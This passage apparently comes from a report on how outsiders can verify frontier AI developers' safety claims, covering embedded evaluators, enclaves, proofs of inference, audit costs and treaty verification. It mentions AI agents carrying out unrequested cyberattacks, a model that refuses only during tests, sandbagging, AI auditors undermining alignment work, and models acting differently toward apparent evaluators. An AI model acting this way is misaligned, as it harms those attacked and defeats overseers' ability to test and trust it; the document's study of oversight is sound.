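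| Report with redactions | The developer's account, often with unpublished parts | Nearly everything | Frontier models |
| Staff on site | Records, interviews, some internal tools | That the records are true and nothing important is missing | Frontier models, including unreleased ones |
| Interface for the verifier's code | Results of agreed calculations | That the developer ran the code on the right model | 405 billion weights (an open model) |
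| Secure enclave | The same results, with proof of which code ran | The chip, and the choice of model | 7 to 70 billion weights, as an estimate of what is feasible |
| Cryptographic proof | Proof that a particular model gave a particular reply | The proof software, and whatever the developer runs without proofs | 400 billion weights (an open model) |

The methods in the lower rows require less trust in the developer but also cover less. An outsider working in the developer's office might hear about a model that the developer never mentioned, while a cryptographic proof covers only the replies it comes with.

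### Reports with redactions

In the simplest arrangement, the developer writes a report on its own risks, shows an evaluator a fuller version than the public gets, and lets the evaluator publish an opinion. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports this way several times. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's report of February 2026. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a supplement that included results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

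Reading the fuller, private version of a report can change an outsider's conclusions. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two but adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

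This arrangement leaks little, because the evaluator sees only what the developer has chosen to write down. But the evaluator can only read about the developer's probes, not run them, and can't tell whether the private version is complete. Readers, in turn, can't tell what the developer might have blocked. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto also affects which reviews the public sees.

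### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for competitors. He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

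One argument for the proposal came from an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also come from models that a company uses internally long before releasing them.

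Having evaluators work inside the company is also safer than sending them its secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this arrangement lets companies give deeper access while keeping stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It also recommends giving evaluators the same access as company staff who do similar work. The weights can stay on the company's machines, but upload limits can't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn, so the company still depends on contracts and on checking what evaluators publish.

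Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six people, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

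### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. About nine of the eleven weeks came before the October announcement, so the assessment is better evidence of how the earlier terms of access worked than of how the new ones do.

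METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers go faster.

The missing evidence matters because the published evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR had seen further evidence and settled on about two, the figure AP (2026) reported. Nobody outside can judge whether that evidence should have persuaded it. Brinsa reports that METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than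 would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

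METR based its assessment on records and interviews, not interpretability. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Evaluators who can't run a model can't record its activations, train a probe on them or patch them. In the terms Casper and colleagues introduced, METR had extensive outside-the-box access but no white-box access to the models that mattered most. That access suited a question about how fast a company was moving, but it would not settle whether one of its models had a hidden objective.

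The October terms might allow more. If Anthropic's risk team can use the company's interpretability tools, METR's six staff may be able to use them too. But "employee-like" is imprecise, because companies restrict even their own employees' access to weights. An agreement would have to name weights, activations and the tools for reading them before outsiders could rely on evaluators having access to all three.

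### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
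| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that existing tests may have missed | Can question versions of the model saved during the run; training transcripts |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Model internals, in order to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers, using Goodfire's own software |

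Only Goodfire's pilot is described as an analysis of model internals, and it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers improve the company's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but a regulator would need a project designed to test OpenAI's claims.

Apollo's pilot comes closer to an audit. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and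 explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these reporting rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the agreement. They stop a company from presenting a restricted audit as a full one, although readers still don't see the missing evidence.

Critics thought OpenAI had broken its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, although he welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

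### Can an invited evaluator stay independent?

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Evaluators' dependence on access is probably a bigger problem than their dependence on tokens. During the METR assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and neither company has to invite the same evaluators back. An evaluator whose staff, reputation and research all rely on access to frontier companies has a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody threatens it. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank supervisor acts for the state and a bank can't choose a friendlier one. People can also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols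 include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which may reduce this risk.

So far, METR has been willing to disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence against capture, but it can't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened a major release.

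According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), these evaluations could fail if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other researchers can't help develop those methods.

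Cotra's objection applies especially to interpretability. In Mahale's experiment, equally defensible settings usually produced different accounts of the same small model. If an embedded evaluator reported only that a circuit looked harmless, readers would not know whether another metric would have reversed the result. Evaluators could often publish the metric, thresholds, error rates and control test results without revealing weights or training methods. Their contracts could specify in advance that these details may not be redacted.

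### Running code on a model without holding it

A verifier can also send code to the developer and receive only the results. For example, to test whether a model recognises requests for help with weapons, the verifier writes a program that runs 10,000 prompts, trains a probe on the activations at one layer and returns a score for each prompt. At two bytes per score, the output is 20 kilobytes. The raw activations at that layer, for just one token per prompt, would take up about 82 megabytes in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

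The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, has already run researchers' interpretability code on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. Anyone can download those weights, so the model's owner loses nothing if the interface leaks them. With a closed model, the developer would have to check every program for attempts to extract weights or training details, and might reject some useful programs. Even returning a trained probe reveals something about the model, because the probe contains a coefficient for each activation.

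The verifier must trust whoever runs the server. A dishonest developer could run the code on a safer model or invent the scores. It could also log the verifier's prompts, unless the verifier can forbid this, as the European Commission can. Repeating a test with small changes might expose careless cheating, but not a developer that consistently substitutes another model.

A secure enclave makes some of this cheating harder. The enclave is a protected part of a processor, and its memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. An audit might proceed as follows:

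1. Both sides inspect the audit program and agree what it may output.
2. The chip loads the program, calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The verifier checks the signature, and so knows that the enclave is running the agreed program.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the verifier sends in encrypted test prompts. Neither side sees the other's.
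5. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

The results still reveal some information, and a verifier could design its prompts to learn about training methods from the scores. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's physical security, since researchers have broken several enclave designs by tampering with hardware or measuring how it behaves. That may be acceptable for an auditor and a company in the same country, but two hostile states would need equipment that both trust.

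An audit in the enclave also doesn't show whether the weights it received belong to the model that customers use. The enclave could publish a fingerprint of the weights along with the results, but someone would have to check that the model in service had the same fingerprint. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that enclave audits are so far feasible only for models with up to about 70 billion weights.

### Proving which model answered

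Cryptography can link a fingerprint to the model in service without anyone having to trust a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone did a calculation correctly, which keeps chosen inputs secret, in this case the model's weights.

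The developer first publishes a commitment C, a piece of data calculated from the weights. It can't later swap in other weights and still produce valid proofs for C. When the model replies to a prompt, the developer calculates a proof P. Anyone can then run

Verify(C, prompt, reply, P),

which should accept only if the model behind C produced that reply to that prompt. The verifier never sees the weights or the activations.

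The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) gives the costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
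| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |

This is a large improvement. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. An overhead of 72 times is still far too high to prove every reply from a popular chatbot, but a verifier can check a random sample, as long as the developer doesn't know in advance which replies will be chosen. If 1% of replies secretly came from another model, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 110 tokens per second, proving 300 replies of 1,024 tokens each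 would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or require the verifier to know more. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) turns activations into compact codes that stay similar when the activations change slightly, so a check can detect a modified model without raising false alarms over harmless rounding differences. Whoever checks a code has to run the genuine model again, and so needs its weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking samples of the calculation instead of proving all of it.

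The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound and does not reveal the model's weights. But the protocol exists as a technical paper, a Lean version and the code that runs, and Anthropic does not promise that the three match, so people still have to check that by hand.

Even a perfect proof would show only which model ran, not how it tends to behave. Suppose a developer commits to Santos-Grueiro's model B, which refuses reliably only during tests. FlashProve could prove that B produced every refusal in the test, and later that B produced the instructions for a weapon. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would have revealed the danger beforehand. In the inspection game, such proofs reduce s, the chance that a cheat can pass off a clean model as the one it uses. They don't improve p or q, which depend on how well the verifier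 can tell a bad model from a good one.

Proofs would be more useful combined with a white-box audit. Auditors could examine the weights on site or in an enclave, confirm that they match the commitment C, and publish their findings. Customers or regulators could then check that replies come from the audited model. Any retraining would require a new commitment and perhaps a new audit. In principle, the same mathematics could also prove a probe's score, since w · x + b takes only a little more arithmetic on activations the model has already computed. A developer could then show that an agreed probe gave a particular score on particular prompts without revealing the activations, but the verifier would still need to know how often the probe is wrong.

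Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs could do this only for models that a company has declared. A company could secretly train a stronger model and use it internally without ever producing a proof for it, so a verifier would have to find that model by other means, such as tracking chips or talking to staff.

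## What does an audit of model internals cost, and who can carry one out?

Even with full access, an auditor needs chips, storage, tools built for the model, and people who can use them. Suppose the auditor rents H100 chips for $3 an hour each and storage for $20 per terabyte per month. These are round figures, not market quotes, but they are close enough to show which parts of an audit are expensive.

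### Recording and storing activations

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and produces 16,384 activations per token after each one. At 2 bytes per activation, that makes

126 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 4.1 million bytes

per token. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, but their activations fill about 4.1 petabytes, a million times as much.

Computing these activations costs about $1,700, much less than the $82,000 a month it would cost to store them all. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a billion tokens need about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ per second. If it averages 40% of that, the run takes about 570 chip-hours. The auditor has to spread the work over at least 11 chips, because the weights fill 810 gigabytes and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

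An auditor who knows beforehand what to look for can process the activations as the model produces them and throw most of them away.

| What the auditor keeps from a billion tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| All activations | 4.1 petabytes |
| Activations at one layer | 33 terabytes |
| 60 active features per token at one layer, with their strengths | About 300 gigabytes |
| Activations at one layer, for the last token of each 1,000-token conversation | 33 gigabytes |
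| One probe score per token | 2 gigabytes |

Many audits need far fewer than a billion tokens. For three of the five white-box tools in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used activations from only 50 prompts, at a single layer.

The drawback is that an auditor can't use stored probe scores to answer questions that come up later. The auditor can run the model again only if they still have the original prompts and access to the same weights. An outside auditor whose access ends after 20 days may therefore have more reason than the developer to store activations.

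Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again, though the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. They wanted to train many autoencoders on the same activations, and they work at Google DeepMind, which doesn't pay retail prices for disks. At the rental prices assumed here, however, running Llama again is much cheaper than storing its activations for a month.

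### Why autoencoders cost more than probes

To build a probe for Llama 3.1 405B, an auditor might run 500 example questions of 50 tokens each through the model. That takes less than a minute of one chip's computing time, and the activations at one layer for the last token of each question fill 16 megabytes. A laptop can train the probe on them. Most of the work is in choosing good examples and finding out what the probe has learned.

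A sparse autoencoder has no labelled examples to learn from, so it needs billions of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. This took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. That is about 6 × 10²² operations, or 44,000 hours on an H100, which would cost roughly $130,000. Supplying the chips with data was also difficult, because training a single autoencoder at full speed on the model with 9 billion weights required reading more than a gigabyte of activations from disk every second.

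The sequel, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) introduces, was several times larger.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights; some layers of the version with 27 billion | All sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights |
| Data stored | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Weights in the finished tools | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |

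The finished tools have many times more weights than the models they describe, and the largest of those models is only a fifteenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

For a larger model, the price depends mostly on how many features the auditor wants. An autoencoder that reads n activations and has M features contains about 2nM weights, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. With T tokens, the total is

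6 × 2nM × T = 12nMT.

Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for many of their autoencoders. The same amount of text gives these costs for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Features | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072, a common size in Gemma Scope | 145 | $430 |
| 30 million, about as many as Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 billion, Amodei's guess for a small model | 1.1 million | $3.3 million |

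Running Llama on the 8 billion tokens adds about $14,000, but a single run can serve all 126 layers. Training the smallest autoencoders for every layer would then cost less than $70,000, while training autoencoders with 30 million features per layer would cost over $12 million. More efficient training methods could lower these costs, but finding rare features would probably require more text, which would raise them.

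A developer that retrains its model may also need new tools. Google reduced this work by training autoencoders on the basic version of each Gemma 3 model and then fine-tuning them for the chat version, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

Someone also has to work out what the features mean. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that having a language model judge 2,048 features costs about $420, or 20 cents each. At that rate, 30 million features would cost about $6 million. The estimate is for a model that predicts the structure of proteins, so it is only a rough guide to the cost for language models. Judging only features that appeared in several separately trained autoencoders cut the cost to $43, but this filter requires training the extra autoencoders, and in a smaller trial it found only about half as many meaningful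 features.

### What skilled people cost

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that their method captured just a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours each, 100 such prompts would take 300 hours.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a technical expert in the US government costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. That is about $190 an hour, so the expert's time on the 100 prompts would cost almost $60,000, while generating the activations for them would cost a few cents.

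Auditing games give a better idea of what a whole investigation takes. In the sandbagging game, the blue team spent up to 240 person-hours on five models. At the same hourly rate, that would cost about $47,000, or a little over $9,000 per model. This excludes the time the team spent developing and checking its methods, which Taylor and colleagues let it do before the timed period began. A team of four could have finished in about a week and a half, but it would still have got most of the answers wrong.

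An audit of the whole company needs a wider range of people. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't know how to do. By that standard, interpretability researchers could examine a model's activations but would need colleagues to judge its training data or the company's security.

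### How much of the work can AI do?

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, presents three AI agents meant to save researchers' time. One played the hidden-objective game that Marks and colleagues had given to four human teams. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

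Pooling attempts works only if someone can recognise the right answer. If each of ten attempts had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to tell it apart from the wrong ones. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

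An AuditBench investigator writes 25,000 tokens per attempt, which would cost about 13 cents with a small model priced at $5 per million tokens. Sixteen attempts would cost $2, not counting the text the investigator reads or the computing for the model under investigation. The sandbagging game cost $9,000 per model, but it was a different and harder task, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that an auditor can afford to repeat an automated search hundreds of times, which no human team could do.

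Automated auditors have improved since 2025. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) found that the best models matched or beat AI-assisted people at identifying sabotage in research records, though both missed most of it. There is less evidence on how well AI can read model internals, though Claude did much of the routine work in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1. So as of late 2026, AI can do most of the searching, but people still have to decide what a finding means and whether to act on it, as Bowman did in Anthropic's test with the overt saboteurs.

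AI auditors may themselves be untrustworthy. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and that in the worst case these models might actively undermine the company's alignment work. A more ordinary problem is that an auditor built by the same company, from similar data, may share the blind spots of the model it examines. Running the auditor 16 times doesn't help, because every copy has the same blind spots.

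The audited model might also recognise an automated auditor. Krywko describes research by Transluce showing that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. An AI auditor with a recognisable style of questioning could have a similar effect.

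Verifiers can reduce these risks by using auditors from several developers and having people recheck a random sample of the models that the auditors cleared. They can also slip in models with known flaws and count how many the auditors miss. But preparing those models and rechecking the results takes skilled people, which reduces the savings.

### Who has the people and the machines?

Only the developers have everything an audit of a closed frontier model needs. They hold the weights, own or rent the chips, and employ many of the people who invented the methods. The main outside groups are two government institutes and a few nonprofits and companies, such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, FAR.AI and Goodfire. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each.

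There are so few evaluators that it is hard to find independent ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. People move between the two, and some have personal ties. METR, one of the evaluators, says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Companies and safety officials respond to the criticism by saying that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without lowering quality, and propose accrediting auditors and creating a separate body to supervise them.

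The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded public team for which figures are available. It has £360 million of government money (about $480 million) and roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff. Neither source gives the number who work on interpretability. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

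The US institute, CAISI, is much smaller and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Published figures for its budget differ, partly because its 2026 funding combines a $10 million appropriation with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

| Annual budget of the US institute | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding for fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million |
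| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for basic evaluations and standards | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | $84 million |

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the institute in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If the 2026 budget were spent only on technical experts, it would pay for at most 43 at $350,000 each. IFP's larger budget includes roughly $6 million for computing, enough to cover the chip time for Gemma Scope more than 40 times over. A government that wanted to build tools like Gemma Scope could afford the chips, but would have more trouble finding the people and getting the model weights.

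The US institute also has problems that money alone wouldn't solve. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Unless it publishes, auditors elsewhere can't learn from its methods or check its results.

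### Dependence on developers

An auditor usually examines a closed model on the developer's own chips, so a larger budget doesn't help if the developer refuses to run the job. Britain's institute has no regulatory power and isn't told how companies train their top models. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders usually get access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

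Expensive tools increase this dependence. An outside auditor can train a probe during a short visit, but would probably have to borrow the developer's autoencoder. The developer chose the text used to train it, and if that text contained few examples of a dangerous behaviour, the autoencoder could lack the relevant features. If the developer allows fine-tuning, the auditor could plant a flaw in a copy of the model and check whether the autoencoder reveals it.

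Countries without an institute are in an even weaker position, although having one doesn't guarantee access. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to Britain's, according to The New York Times. Yet when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Britain's was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. Britain's institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so other countries see at most part of the evidence.

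Smaller countries can study open models. Anthropic (2025) released free software for tracing circuits in them, and Google's autoencoders are free to download. On IFP's figures, five experts would cost $1.75 million a year, and probably less where salaries are lower. Such a team could train local specialists and check published methods, but it couldn't examine the closed models that people in its country use. To get those models audited, smaller countries would have to negotiate access together or rely on someone else's audit. EU members already have a version of the joint approach, since the AI Office can demand access for all of them.

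### Which costs fall and which grow with the model

Automation is making it cheaper to question models and label features, and researchers can use free tools instead of building their own. But other costs rise with model size, some much faster than others. Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and 3,584 activations per layer, can be compared with Llama 3.1 405B.

| Cost driver | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 405B | Increase |
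|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer, which set the cost of an autoencoder with a fixed number of features | 3,584 | 16,384 | 5 times |
| Activations per token in all layers, which set the cost of storage | 151,000 | 2.1 million | 14 times |
| Operations per token, which set the cost of running the model | 18 billion | 810 billion | 45 times |
| Pairs of attention heads, which set the cost of testing every connection between them | 225,000 | 130 million | 580 times |

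A probe takes little more compute on the larger model, which can still process a few hundred examples in about a minute. By contrast, testing every pair of heads in Llama on 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens would take about 1.5 million chip-hours and cost over $4 million. Researchers can estimate the effects from gradients with far fewer runs, but less accurately. Google DeepMind suggests using smaller autoencoder-like tools for circuit work because this work can require a great deal of compute, especially with bigger models.

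Longer tasks also require more human work. Anthropic said it would need better methods, perhaps with AI assistance, to trace circuits through reasoning that runs to thousands of words. Cheap automated testing also gives people more to read. At five minutes each, the 2,100 transcripts in Anthropic's saboteur test would have taken 175 hours to read. Bowman had two hours, so he relied on the automated auditor's scores to choose which transcripts to open.

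## Could rival states use interpretability to check each other's AI?

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on chips, data centres and training runs, and cover the models themselves late, if at all.

### Counting chips

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to judge which AI agreements states could verify. They assume that developers can spread one training run over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

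| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

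In one of their schemes for regulating data centres, states install simple monitoring hardware in the centres and build another one that both sides have inspected. Programs there can check sensitive calculations without revealing them. Like Brundage and colleagues, they consider hardware easier to control than data or algorithms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. A verifier would first have to find the AI chips. Inspectors could start counting them and putting up cameras almost immediately. Future chips could also reveal their rough location by answering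 signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

The verifier would then have to show that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run. Data centres could log their work, and the verifier could rerun a sample of it and add up the unexplained time. For example, 10,000 H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 6.9 million of them, the other 300,000 are enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations, far below a treaty limit of, say, 10²⁵. However, two dozen such data centres could break the limit by pooling their unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart therefore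 favour restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but could not be used efficiently in a training run spread over many groups.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine several such methods into six largely independent layers of verification, all of which a cheating state would have to get past. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

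### Where the models come in

Scher and Thiergart's last goal is to let states trust evaluations of each other's AI models. The verifier has to test the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test has to work. Secure enclaves could help with the first two requirements, although existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The third may be impossible to meet for many important properties, because the science of evaluation is so young. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

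Interpretability would fit here, but neither the report's executive summary nor MIRI's later summary mentions it. Harack and colleagues discuss model evaluation in an appendix and list sandbagging there among the open-ended challenges. These omissions are weak evidence against interpretability. Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024, four months before the first auditing game with a hidden objective. They also chose their goals to illustrate verification methods, not because they thought those goals were the most desirable.

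They also suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, much as the law article on treaty-following AI proposes. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for future ones. MIRI notes that nothing yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing such training, and in a treaty between states, the government that owns the model always has the weights.

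### What a treaty partner would have to establish

In the earlier example, two states promise not to use AI against each other's power grids. One state presents an agent for inspection, and the other uses a probe and finds no sign that the agent would carry out such an attack. That result is informative only if everything in the left-hand column is true.

| What has to be true | Best evidence for it | What interpretability adds |
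|---|---|---|
| The model on show is the one in use | Fingerprints of the weights, continuous monitoring | Almost nothing |
| The state has no other model for the job | Chip records, intelligence, informants | Almost nothing |
| Nobody has tampered with the tool | Code and machines that both sides have checked | Some help, through trials on models with planted flaws |
| Nobody has prepared the model to pass | Surprise tests, retraining, a search of the weights | Potentially a lot |
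| Both sides agree what the result means | Joint trials, thresholds fixed in advance | Little until there are agreed standards |

MIRI suggests requiring proof that the tested weights match those used in training or deployment, which would catch a state that presented a weaker model. This could work for a model that stays in a monitored data centre, but it would be much harder for a copy on a drone or a submarine. Even if the weights match, the whole system may behave differently from the tested model, because the owner can change the agent's instructions or pass requests it refuses to a second model that obeys. Harack and colleagues point out that reliable digital verification usually has to cover the whole stack of hardware and software.

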